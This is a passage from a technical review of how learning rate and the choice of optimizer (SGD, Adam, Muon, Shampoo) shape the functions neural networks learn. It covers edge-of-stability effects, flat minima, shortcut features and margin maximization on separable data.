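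These results show that the learning rate rules out some functions however the run started, but they do not determine which of the remaining functions a run will find. Which functions it rules out depends on the architecture. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot compute a certain function unless the step size shrinks to zero, while a network with two hidden layers can compute it at a stable minimum.

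### More inputs weaken the constraint

Flatness is still linked to smooth functions, to some extent, when a network has many inputs. The first layer of a network multiplies the input by weights, so a small change in those weights has an effect similar to a small change in the input. Ma and Ying (2021) use this in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* to show that flat minima limit how steeply a network's output changes with its input.

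The guarantee about test error becomes much weaker as the number of inputs grows. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that stable networks with one hidden layer still generalize as the number of training examples *n* grows, but with *d* inputs their worst-case error cannot fall faster than *n*^(−2/(*d*+1)). With ten inputs, cutting that error to a tenth takes at least 300,000 times as much data.

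This happens because flatness constrains the network only weakly near the edges of the data. The share of a ball's volume that lies within a tenth of its radius from the surface is 10% in one dimension, 65% in ten and over 99% in 50. In high dimensions, a ReLU unit can therefore easily point in a direction where it switches on for only a few training examples. The Hessian averages over all the examples, so a unit that is active on one in a thousand adds little curvature even if its weights are large. Liang and colleagues call the resulting pattern neural shattering. A network with many such units can be flat and still fit the data in small, unrelated pieces.

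In one experiment, gradient descent with a large learning rate produced this pattern, with a mean squared error of about 1.105. Adding a penalty on the squared weights prevented the pattern and lowered the error to about 0.055. The penalty changes the loss landscape, and in this case it improved generalization far more than the stability limit did. The two networks have very different errors, so they learned different functions, and the first network shows that a function can pass the stability test and still generalize badly. The lower bound concerns the worst function in the permitted set, so ordinary training on easier targets may do better.

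### Initial learning rates in image classifiers

The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and a fixed learning rate, while practitioners usually start with a large rate and reduce it later. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, tested how the initial rate affects the final network. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 by SGD in batches of 128 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) at a fixed rate, then for another 200 epochs at a rate low enough for training to converge.

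Many image classifiers normalize the signals inside the network, so that scaling up a layer's weights leaves the function unchanged but makes a given step smaller relative to the weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues made the whole network insensitive to the scale of its weights and held their total length fixed, so that the learning rate had the same meaning throughout a run. The results fall into four ranges:

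| Initial learning rate | Behavior at that rate | Test accuracy after switching to a low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Converges | Unchanged, unless the new rate is much higher than the old one |
| Just too high to converge | Loss hovers above its minimum | Highest, and the same for every final rate |
| Higher | Loss hovers at a higher level | Lower, and dependent on the final rate |
| Very high | Accuracy no better than guessing | Can still beat training from scratch at a low rate |

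The runs differed only in what came before their low final learning rates, all of which would have been stable from the start. Their accuracies differ, so they learned different functions, and the earlier part of training has a lasting effect. If only the 2/η limit at the end of training mattered, every initial rate would give similar accuracy.

If the initial rate is too high, the usual switch directly to a low rate loses accuracy, but adding an intermediate stage in the best range restored almost all of it. The boundary of the best range depends on the length of training. With a limit of 20,000 epochs instead of 200, runs at constant rates slightly above the boundary converged and reached about the same accuracy as the two-stage runs. So the two-stage schedule is partly a faster way to find solutions that a constant rate can also find, although Sadrtdinov and colleagues expect that a constant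 rate would not reach the very best ones in any realistic number of epochs.

### Fewer features, up to a point

The functions may differ because the learning rate influences how many features a network uses. Sadrtdinov and colleagues built a classification task with 16 features, each sufficient to classify every example, and tested the trained networks on inputs that contained only one feature. Networks trained at low rates had similar, mediocre accuracy on all 16. Those trained in the best range relied heavily on a few, and still did after the switch to a low rate. This pattern held on average over 50 runs, but the favored features could vary between runs, depending on the random start.

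They then ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, splitting each test image into coarse, medium and fine patterns. In the ResNet-18, the initial rates that gave the best final accuracy also gave the highest accuracy on medium patterns alone. At low rates, the network relied slightly more on background color and coarse shapes. The effect was weaker in a smaller convolutional network. These tests compare outputs on new inputs, so they are direct evidence that the learning rate changed the function the network learned. Since the runs used SGD, a higher rate also increased the effect of minibatch noise, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the stability limit.

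Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2023) that training for a while at a learning rate where the loss stays level leads to networks in which fewer hidden units respond to each input. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that sparsity peaked and then declined as the rate rose further, whereas earlier work had reported that it simply increases with the rate. In the diagonal network above, the larger rate gave the less sparse function, because the sparse solution that small steps reached was also the sharper one. Whether large steps favor sparse functions seems to depend on whether those functions have flat parameter settings.

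### Sharpness as a predictor of test error

If large steps improved generalization by finding flatter solutions, flatter networks should have lower test error, whatever schedule produced them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues checked this by comparing finished networks at the same training loss, measuring flatness by the average size of the minibatch gradients rather than the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Smaller gradients tended to accompany lower test error, both across all the networks and among those that shared the same first stage of training. But the relationship did not hold, and could even reverse, between networks with different first stages. Some groups had similar test error even though their average gradient sizes differed almost twofold.

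*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, and a 2023 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues both question how well sharpness predicts generalization. One explanation is that the learning rate affects the features and the sharpness separately. The two would then be correlated among networks that differ mainly in learning rate, but not in a more varied group. Rescaling a network's weights can also change its sharpness without changing the function it computes, and the shattered networks of Liang and colleagues are flat but generalize badly. So low sharpness is neither necessary nor sufficient for low test error, even though the 2/η limit does restrict the functions that a run can learn.

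### Which examples benefit from the edge of stability

An average test accuracy can also hide changes that help on some inputs and hurt on others. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, looked for such changes by splitting a training run in two. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using full-batch gradient descent, a squared-error loss and η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached the stability limit of 2/η = 200, they continued one copy of the run at the same learning rate and another at half that rate, which raised its limit to 400. The second copy therefore left the edge of stability until its sharpness had risen again.

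They tracked four groups of 50 images:

- typical images, close to the average of their class;
- images near the boundary between the two classes;
- outliers, made by moving typical images three times the distance between the class averages, away from the other class;
- typical images with the wrong label.

Kwag and colleagues compared the two copies at equal values of η times the number of steps, which removes the simple advantage of larger steps. In the median over five random starts, staying at the edge lowered the loss faster for the outliers and mislabeled images, and more slowly for the typical and boundary images.

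The push towards lower sharpness that Damian and colleagues derived explains how a limit on the whole network can favor some examples. If ℓ_k is the loss on group *k* and *S* is the sharpness, the push changes ℓ_k at a rate proportional to

$$-\langle \nabla \ell_k, \nabla S\rangle.$$

A group benefits when the changes that lower the sharpness also lower the group's loss. Kwag and colleagues measured how closely each group's gradient lined up with the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and how large the gradient was in that direction. Both had to be high for a group to benefit.

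To test the role of direction, they moved the outliers the same distance but in random directions. The group's gradient no longer lined up with the top eigenvector, and the advantage of staying at the edge largely disappeared. To test the role of gradient size, they changed the loss to cross-entropy, whose gradients vanish once a network classifies an example confidently. The outliers' gradients then became very small, and only the mislabeled images benefited. Among the ordinary training images, the correlation between distance from the class average and alignment with the top eigenvector rose from −0.11 before the run reached the edge to 0.39 when it got there.

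Qiao and colleagues' result that large steps prevent memorization limits which solutions training can settle on when a network has one input variable. Kwag and colleagues' finding that mislabeled images are learned faster is about how quickly the loss falls over a limited period with 3,072 input variables, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. With that many input variables, neural shattering makes it easy to isolate a few examples. In a small two-dimensional experiment, Kwag and colleagues found two units that were active on 88% and 75% of a group of outliers but on at most 1.5% of the remaining data.

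At the same point in training, the two copies of a run fit different examples, so they have learned different functions. It is less clear whether the finished networks differ. Copies that split well after the run reached the edge of stability ended up with similar results. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew. On small ImageNet photographs, staying at the edge helped outliers when there were two or three classes, but with five or ten classes every group did better after leaving it.

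Kwag and colleagues also tested the networks on new images of cats and dogs. In this dataset, the boundary images were the furthest from their class averages and benefited most from the edge. The copy that stayed at the edge was more accurate on boundary images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool the network. When they made the outliers more extreme, so that the outliers benefited instead, the copy that had left the edge was more accurate on the altered images. This suggests that the same learning rate can make a network more or less robust depending on the training data, but each comparison used a single random start.

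## Do SGD, Adam and Muon learn different functions at the same training loss?

Even at a tiny learning rate, Adam and Muon can take a different path than SGD from the same starting weights. Showing that these paths end at different functions is harder. Optimizers also differ in training speed and in the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) that work best, and any of these can change a network's outputs. A convincing comparison has to match the runs on training loss and tune each optimizer with equal care.

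### A problem built to make adaptive methods fail

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues gave the best-known early warning in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017). They constructed a least-squares problem in which adaptive methods such as Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad fit the training data and fail on new examples. A linear model has to predict a label of +1 or −1 from a long list of input entries:

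- The first entry equals the label.
- The second and third entries are always 1.
- Every example also has private entries, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. An example with the label +1 has one of them, and an example with the label −1 has five.

Suppose 60 of 100 training examples have the label +1. An adaptive method that starts with all weights at zero divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, so every weight moves by the same amount. The three shared weights and the private weights of the positive examples go up, and the private weights of the negative examples go down. When the weights have size *s*, the output is (1 + 2 + 1)*s* = 4*s* on a positive training example and (−1 + 2 − 5)*s* = −4*s* on a negative one. The errors are the same size on every example, so the next gradient is proportional to the first and the weights stay equal in size. Training ends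 with a perfect fit at *s* = ¼.

On a new example, the private entries are ones that training never touched, so their weights are still zero and only the three shared weights count. Gradient descent from zero also fits the training data perfectly, but it reaches the solution with the smallest weights:

| Method | Training examples | New example, label +1 | New example, label −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
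| Gradient descent | perfect fit | 0.99 | −0.94 |
| Adaptive methods | perfect fit | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The adaptive methods give a positive output for every new example, and so misclassify all the negative ones.

The Hessian of this loss is the same everywhere, so the two solutions have the same sharpness, the same volume of near-solutions and the same learning coefficient λ, which is 50. The shape of the loss therefore cannot distinguish them, but a prior can. Under a normal prior centered on zero, the parameter settings that fit the data exactly make, on average, the same prediction as gradient descent.

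Wilson and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and recurrent networks on language modeling and parsing. The adaptive methods often had worse test error than SGD, even when their training loss was lower. Later work traced much of this gap to tuning. Loshchilov and Hutter noted in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) that Adam, as usually implemented, scales down weight decay along with the gradients, so weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW, which corrects this, was competitive with SGD on image classification.

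*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) found that tuning more of each optimizer's settings removed the differences Wilson and colleagues had reported. One of these settings was δ, the constant in the denominator of Adam's update. When δ is much larger than the typical gradient, the denominator is nearly the same for every parameter, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. A search that includes δ therefore cannot do much worse with Adam than with momentum.

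These studies undermine the general claim that adaptive methods generalize worse. They do not show that networks trained with different optimizers compute the same function, because two networks can have equal test error and make different mistakes.

### Features that SGD passes over

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where SGD and Adam rely on different features of the input. The data are two-dimensional, with the negative class in one cluster on the left and the positive class in two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. The best boundary is bent, but a vertical line separates the classes nearly as well.

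They prove that in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, gradient flow turns every unit to point horizontally, so the decision boundary is the vertical line. For Adam, they analyze a simplified version, sign descent, which drops the running averages. Sign descent moves both of a unit's weights by the same amount, however small one of the gradients is. As a result, units that push the output toward the positive class end up pointing diagonally upwards or downwards, depending on which side they started, and the boundary becomes $x_1 = -|x_2|/3$.

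The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the output. Under this loss the weights grow without limit, so the theorems describe only their directions, as margin results do for classifiers whose loss has no finite minimum. The contrast also depends on the data, because gradient descent learns a bent boundary too when Vasudeva and colleagues shrink the clusters to single points. For the cluster spacing in their main experiments, their formulas imply that 30% of the positive units use the vertical direction under gradient descent and 59% under Adam. In experiments on finite samples with the usual cross-entropy loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher.

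A preference for simple features matters more when the training data contain a misleading shortcut. Photographs of waterbirds, for example, usually have water in the background, so a network can classify most of them without looking at the bird. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on several such datasets. They measured accuracy on the worst group, usually the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

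| Dataset | Shortcut | SGD | Adam | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | a digit above the photograph | 0.8% | 14.2% | one learning rate each |
| Waterbirds | background | 72.0% | 73.4% | SGD settings from earlier work, four tried for Adam |
| CelebA | gender, when classifying hair color | 67.6% | 68.2% | as for Waterbirds |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 54.4% | 67.2% | one learning rate for SGD, two for Adam |
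| CivilComments | mentions of demographic groups | 43.7% | 69.6% | as for MultiNLI |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On CivilComments, SGD was also about 11 points behind on average accuracy, so a poorly chosen learning rate could account for much of the gap. MultiNLI is more informative because the average accuracies were close (80.2% and 81.8%), while worst-group accuracy differed by 13 points. However, Vasudeva and colleagues did not match the training losses on CivilComments or MultiNLI.

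Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam at matched training loss on a synthetic task and searched over learning rates for both. The label is a complicated function of eight input bits, but one other bit usually matches it and so offers a shortcut. At the lowest training loss both optimizers reached, test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. To see what the hidden layers had learned, the researchers retrained only the last layer to predict the complicated function. The correlation between its predictions and the correct answer was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam. Networks trained with either optimizer learned the shortcut early, but those trained with Adam later largely dropped it.

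This is good evidence that SGD and Adam can learn different functions at the same training loss, but the size of the gap depends on how the network is initialized. Across four initialization methods, Adam's accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 98.1%, while SGD's ranged from 89.6% to 96.1%. Changing the initialization affected SGD's accuracy almost as much as switching to Adam did. Vasudeva and colleagues add that a preference for simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data.

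### Equal error, different forecasts

*Same Error, Different Function* compares the predictions of networks that are indistinguishable by any error measure. The networks forecast the next day's volatility (how much the price moves) of S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days. The researchers trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, an LSTM and a small transformer with SGD, Adam and Muon. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination and did 13 runs of each.

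The average test errors were almost the same, between 0.575 and 0.591 on a scale where predicting the mean gives about 1. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only 7 of the 66 pairs differed significantly. No combination beat a linear model built on weekly, monthly and quarterly averages, whose error was 0.567.

The researchers then measured the root-mean-square difference between two networks' predictions on the same 564,795 test observations. In a paired experiment, the three optimizers started from identical weights and saw identical batches in the same order. For the fully connected network, the typical errors of SGD and Adam were both about 0.627 and differed by only 0.00002, but their predictions differed by 0.059. Over all twelve comparisons, the predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical error. In eleven of the twelve, predictions from different optimizers were 1.3 to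 7.8 times further apart than predictions from runs of a single optimizer with different starting weights.

The highest of these ratios, for Adam and Muon on the fully connected network, is high mainly because its baseline is small. The two optimizers' predictions were 0.055 apart in the paired experiment and 0.054 apart in the 13-run experiment. In the paired experiment, every run saw the data in the same order, and the baseline, the larger of the two distances between runs of a single optimizer, was 0.007. In the 13-run experiment, random seeds also changed the data order, the baseline was 0.040 and the ratio was 1.35. Reshuffling the data, perhaps together with differences in training length, therefore moved a single optimizer's predictions about three quarters as far as changing the optimizer did.

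The paired runs also differ in weight decay and training length. For the fully connected network, the selected weight decay was 0.002 for SGD, 0.01 for Adam and 0.91 for Muon. In this set-up, weight decay adds a penalty to the loss for SGD and Adam, so those two optimizers were minimizing slightly different objectives. Most runs lasted 50 passes through the data, but the convolutional network trained with SGD had only 7.

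The training losses also differed. The fully connected networks had mean squared training errors of 0.439 with SGD, 0.447 with Adam and 0.450 with Muon. These small gaps matter because the free energy multiplies them by the 2.3 million training observations. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap between SGD and Muon adds about 30,000 to the free energy of Muon's solution. Its λ would have to be about 2,000 lower than SGD's to offset this. The independence assumption exaggerates the figure, because stocks move together, but equal test error still does not imply equal posterior probability.

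The LSTMs trained with Muon relied more on data from the middle of the 100-day window, while those trained with Adam relied mostly on recent days. Portfolios built from the forecasts of two fully connected networks had nearly the same risk-adjusted return, but daily turnover was 16.3% for one and 10.5% for the other.

The researchers also cut the learning rate partway through training, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had done. When they continued running SGD on a trained fully connected network at a tenth of the original rate, the sharpness rose from about 29 to 85 and the training loss kept falling. Some other combinations of network and optimizer responded weakly or not at all.

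### Muon and rare facts

Muon's effect on the learned function should be clearest when some things are much rarer in the data than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* with a simple model in which a weight matrix stores facts. Each fact is an outer product that maps a vector for the question to a vector for the answer. The gradient is a sum of these products, each weighted by how often its fact occurs.

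For example, suppose one fact makes up 99% of the training data and another 1%, the loss is half the squared error, and the matrix starts at zero. At first, gradient descent learns the common fact 99 times as fast as the rare one. Muon takes a step of the same size in every direction of the matrix, so it learns both facts at the same rate.

With Adam, the outcome depends on the vectors. If they lie along the coordinate axes, each fact has its own matrix entry, and dividing each entry by its size equalizes the two. If they are rotated by 45 degrees, the first update before rescaling is proportional to

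$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.49 \\ 0.49 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All four entries are positive and nearly equal, so dividing each by its own size gives a matrix of ones. That matrix is a multiple of the frequent fact alone, and the rare fact gets nothing. With small steps, and sign descent standing in for Adam, the methods have learned the following amounts when the training loss reaches 0.005:

| Method | Frequent fact | Rare fact |
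|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 97% | 4% |
| Sign descent, vectors along the axes | 90% | 90% |
| Sign descent, rotated vectors | 99% | 0% |
| Muon | 90% | 90% |

So at equal training loss, the four runs produce very different predictions for the rare fact. But if training continues, they all end at the same matrix, because the loss in this example has only one minimum. Language-model training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, so differences caused by the order of learning could remain in the final model.

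Wang and colleagues prove a more general version for a one-layer model: Muon learns common and rare classes evenly whatever the vectors are, while Adam can learn them very unevenly. In their experiments, Muon's weight matrices had more even singular values than Adam's. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and Muon makes them equal in each update. On a task that requires knowledge of both common and rare classes, the two optimizers did equally well on the common classes, and Muon did better on the rare ones.

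They also asked which parts of a language model benefit. They trained a GPT-style model with 160 million parameters on web text and applied Muon to some of the matrices and Adam to the rest. After 10,000 steps, the validation losses were:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Query and key matrices (which words attend to which) | 3.89 |
| Value, output and feed-forward matrices | 3.59 |
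| All | 3.57 |

The value, output and feed-forward matrices, which earlier research identified as the main store of facts, account for about 94% of Muon's advantage. This fits the explanation, but it is evidence about training speed. Muon's loss was 0.36 lower after the same number of steps, and a model that is further along in training usually knows more rare facts whichever optimizer it used. Showing that Muon changes what a model knows would require comparing the two optimizers at equal loss, as in the example with two facts.

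### What Adam flattens

The studies discussed so far compare the paths optimizers take during training. Once the loss is close to zero, minibatch noise still moves the weights slowly among solutions, and SGD and Adam drift to different ones. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) derives equations for this drift. Its clearest result is for label noise, random errors that change the training labels at every step.

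Label noise produces gradient noise whose variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature. Where the curvature is higher, the noise is stronger, but so is the pull back to the minimum. SGD's fluctuations therefore have the same variance in every curved direction. Fluctuations along a direction push the weights towards lower curvature in that direction, as the swings at the edge of stability do. Because the fluctuations are equal in every curved direction, together they reduce the sum of the curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian *H*.

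Adam's average of squared gradients for parameter *j* settles at a value proportional to the diagonal entry $H_{jj}$, so Adam divides that parameter's steps by $\sqrt{H_{jj}}$. The variance of its fluctuations shrinks by the same factor, and the combined push is along

$$-\sum_j \frac{\nabla H_{jj}}{\sqrt{H_{jj}}} = -2\,\nabla \sum_j \sqrt{H_{jj}}.$$

Adam then rescales this push again for each parameter, so it lowers the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries, whereas SGD lowers the sum of the entries themselves.

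Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loss in two parameters whose minimizers form a tilted ellipse. If the ellipse has half-lengths 2 and 1 and its long axis lies along the line *x* = *y*, the two measures have their minima at different points:

| Resting point (*x*, *y*) | Sum of diagonal entries | Sum of their square roots |
|---|---|---|
| SGD: (1.41, 1.41) | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| Adam: (0.95, 1.58) | 1.6 | 1.26 |

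Adam's resting point is sharper than SGD's in the ordinary sense but lower on Adam's own measure.

This difference affects the function learned by the diagonal linear networks of the previous section, which multiply each input by a product β of two parameters. If all the inputs have the same typical size, SGD's measure is proportional to the sum of |β| and Adam's to the sum of √|β|. Splitting a β of 1 equally between two inputs leaves SGD's sum at 1 but raises Adam's to 1.41, so Adam favors solutions that use fewer inputs. Li and colleagues found that Adam recovered a sparse target from less data than SGD. Adam had no such advantage in matrix factorization, where the target has low rank, which Adam's measure does not favor.

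These results can be consistent with the earlier ones, where Adam spread its weight over all the features and SGD used few, because the two sets of results describe different stages of training. In the problems of Wilson and Vasudeva, the sizes of Adam's first steps determine the outcome. The drift that Li and colleagues describe happens after the loss is already small and takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Adam can therefore learn richer features or find sparser solutions, depending on the task and the length of training.

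The theory applies only when the learning rate is small, there is no weight decay, and Adam's average of squared gradients changes very slowly. Like Gan's theorem on gradient descent, it also requires the minimizers to form a smooth surface on which λ is the same everywhere, so it doesn't cover what Adam would do if λ varied.

### The optimizer as a design choice

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the optimizer as a source of inductive bias (a preference for some solutions over others), as they do the architecture. When the loss is convex, they reason, the optimizer affects only how fast training reaches the minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, and the one training reaches depends on the path the optimizer takes. The functions a network can learn in practice, which they call its effective expressivity, therefore depend on both the architecture and the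 optimizer. Researchers could design optimizers to produce properties such as sparsity or resistance to forgetting, particularly when adapting a large pretrained model whose architecture they can no longer change.

Different optimizers can reach different functions even on a convex loss, as they do on the least-squares loss of Wilson and colleagues. This can happen when the loss has more than one minimizer, as it does for a linear model with more weights than training examples. The contrast with convex problems is therefore not quite right, and correcting it strengthens the case that the choice of optimizer affects which function is learned.

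Pascanu and colleagues support the argument with small experiments on forgetting. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of the MNIST digits in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. The network forgot the earlier versions less with Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW. Shampoo's preconditioner, unlike Adam's, accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradient of another. With Shampoo, the hidden units' activity also occupied fewer dimensions, although all three runs began from the same weights. In a second experiment, a network learned pairs of digits in sequence. Its accuracy on earlier pairs dropped much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

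In the first experiment, Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training on each task when the test error was lowest. This is a sensible way to compare forgetting, but it leaves training loss and training time unequal across optimizers. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution of their own. The low-dimensional activity under Shampoo is also hard to compare with the even singular values that Wang and colleagues found under Muon, a related method, because those singular values describe the network's weights rather than its activity.

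The analogy with architecture is also limited, because an architecture determines which functions exist in the landscape and how much volume each one fills, and the optimizer changes neither. An architecture can therefore rule out a function no matter how long training lasts, while some of the optimizer effects above shrink with more training or different starting weights. In the two-fact example, the difference between Adam and Muon vanishes at the minimum. In the task with eight input bits, a different initialization reduced Adam's lead over SGD from 8.3 points to 1.7.

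## What picks the solution when the loss has no finite minimum?

In the two-fact example, Adam and Muon ended at the same matrix because the squared error there has only one minimum. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead. Once a classifier gets every training example right, cross-entropy typically has no minimum at all. With two classes, a label *y* of +1 or −1 and an output *f*(*x*), the loss on one example is

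$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right).$$

The product *y f*(*x*) is the example's margin, which is positive when the classification is correct. The loss falls as the margin grows but is never zero at a finite margin. Suppose a linear classifier computes *w* · *x* from its weights *w* and is trained on one example, the input (2, 1) with label +1. The weights (1, 0) give a loss of 0.127, (2, 0) gives 0.018 and (10, 0) gives 0.000000002. Scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so they grow for as long as training continues.

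The predicted class depends only on the sign of the output, so scaling the weights does not change it. Training can therefore settle on a classifier even though the weights never converge, as long as their direction does.

Different optimizers move the weights in different directions. If the weights start at zero, the gradient in this example is always a negative multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves along (2, 1). Both entries of the gradient are negative, so sign descent, the simplified version of Adam from the previous section, raises both weights equally and moves along (1, 1). Both methods drive the loss to zero. But for the new input (−1, 1.5), the weights *s*(2, 1) give an output of −0.5*s*, while *s*(1, 1) gives +0.5*s*. The two classifiers put this input in opposite classes, and each becomes more confident with further training.

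Each direction has the largest training margin under a different definition of the weights' length. Relative to ordinary length, the margin is 2.24 along (2, 1) and 2.12 along (1, 1). Relative to the max-norm, which is the largest absolute value of any single weight, it is 2.5 along (2, 1) and 3 along (1, 1).

### The widest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent behaves this way on every linearly separable dataset, meaning one that some linear classifier gets entirely right. After *t* steps the weights are

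$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction, which maximizes the smallest margin in the dataset relative to the length of the weights. The remainder ρ stays bounded for almost every dataset and never grows faster than log log *t*, so its share of the weights shrinks to zero. In the one-example problem, $\hat w$ is (0.4, 0.2).

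The theorem holds for any starting point. It requires a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, and a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η everywhere. The main steps of the proof are:

1. Some vector *w*\* classifies every example correctly. Moving along *w*\* lowers the loss of every example, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite point. Gradient descent with stable steps does drive the gradient to zero, so the weights must go to infinity.
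2. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks like *e* to the minus its margin. If the smallest margin is 10 and another is 15, the first example contributes with 148 times the weight of the second, and this ratio grows as the weights do. In the end only the examples with the smallest margin, called the support vectors, matter.
3. The weights therefore become a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. This is the condition that identifies the shortest vector with margins of at least 1.
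4. Along $\hat w \log t$ the support vectors have a margin of log *t*, so the gradient shrinks like 1/*t*. Adding up steps of this size gives log *t* again, and the remaining corrections shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

The loss falls like 1/*t* in the number of steps *t*, but the direction of the weights approaches its limit only like 1/log *t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only about halves the error in the direction.

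This slowness weakens the claim that the starting point doesn't matter. If gradient descent on the one-example problem starts at (−1, 2) instead of zero, every step is still a multiple of (2, 1), so the weights are always (−1, 2) + *s*(2, 1) for some *s*. The output for the input (−1, 1.5) is then 4 − 0.5*s*, which changes sign only when *s* reaches 8. At η = 1 this takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps. The starting point has no influence in the limit, but it determines the sign of this output in any feasible run.

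Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by SGD with momentum, and kept going long after it had fitted the training images:

| Epochs | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

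The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls. The theorem predicts this for a linear model, because growing weights raise the loss on every validation example the classifier gets wrong. The pattern in the network is similar, but the error fell by only 0.2 points over the last 3,600 epochs, which is weak evidence that the growing margin was still improving the classifier. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the usual reason to expect an improvement: standard bounds on test error get tighter as the margin grows.

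Changing the tail of the loss can change the solution even when the optimizer stays the same. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) extends the theorem to losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and shows that it fails for polynomial tails. With a loss that falls like one over the margin, an example with margin 10 has only 2.25 times as much weight in the gradient as one with margin 15, so distant examples still affect the direction of the solution.

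### Large steps

What happens if the learning rate breaks the stability condition? Take two examples with label +1 and inputs (1, 4) and (1, −1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). At zero weights the sharpness of the average loss is 2.2, so the condition requires η below 0.91. At η = 20 a run from zero goes as follows:

| Step | Weights | Margins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0.69 |
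| 1 | (10, 15) | 70 and −5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (19.9, 5.1) | 40.2 and 14.9 | 0.0000002 |

The first step overshoots and misclassifies the second example, and the next step corrects the mistake. By then the sharpness is 0.0000004, far below the limit of 0.1, for the same reason that sharpness falls late in ordinary cross-entropy training. From then on the run behaves like one with small steps. The weights point 14 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction and need more than a billion further steps to come within one degree.

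With an exponential loss, $e^{-y f(x)}$, the same run diverges. A misclassified example's gradient grows exponentially with the size of the mistake, and the second step leaves the first example with a margin of about −660,000. Under cross-entropy, that gradient is never longer than the input, which limits the size of the correction. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Wu and colleagues that covers gradient descent on separable data with any constant step size.

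The stability limit therefore cannot rule out any direction that separates the data, because the curvature approaches zero far out along each one, leaving a region that is stable at η = 20. In the squared-error examples of earlier sections, by contrast, a large learning rate ruled out whole functions.

### Networks with several layers

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended these results from linear classifiers to networks whose output is multiplied by *c*ᵏ when all the weights are multiplied by *c*. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property, with *k* equal to the number of layers. For any such network, the margin relative to the length of the weights is the smallest margin divided by ‖*w*‖ᵏ.

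That ratio can go up and down during training, so Lyu and Li work with a smoothed version. If *q*ₙ is the margin of example *n*, it is

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{-\log \sum_n e^{-q_n}}{\lVert w\rVert^k}.$$

The two versions differ by at most the logarithm of the number of examples divided by ‖*w*‖ᵏ, which vanishes as the weights grow. Under gradient flow with an exponential loss, once the network classifies every training example correctly and the sum in the formula is below 1, Lyu and Li prove that

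$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\log\lVert w\rVert} \ge k\left\lVert\frac{du}{d\log\lVert w\rVert}\right\rVert^2,$$

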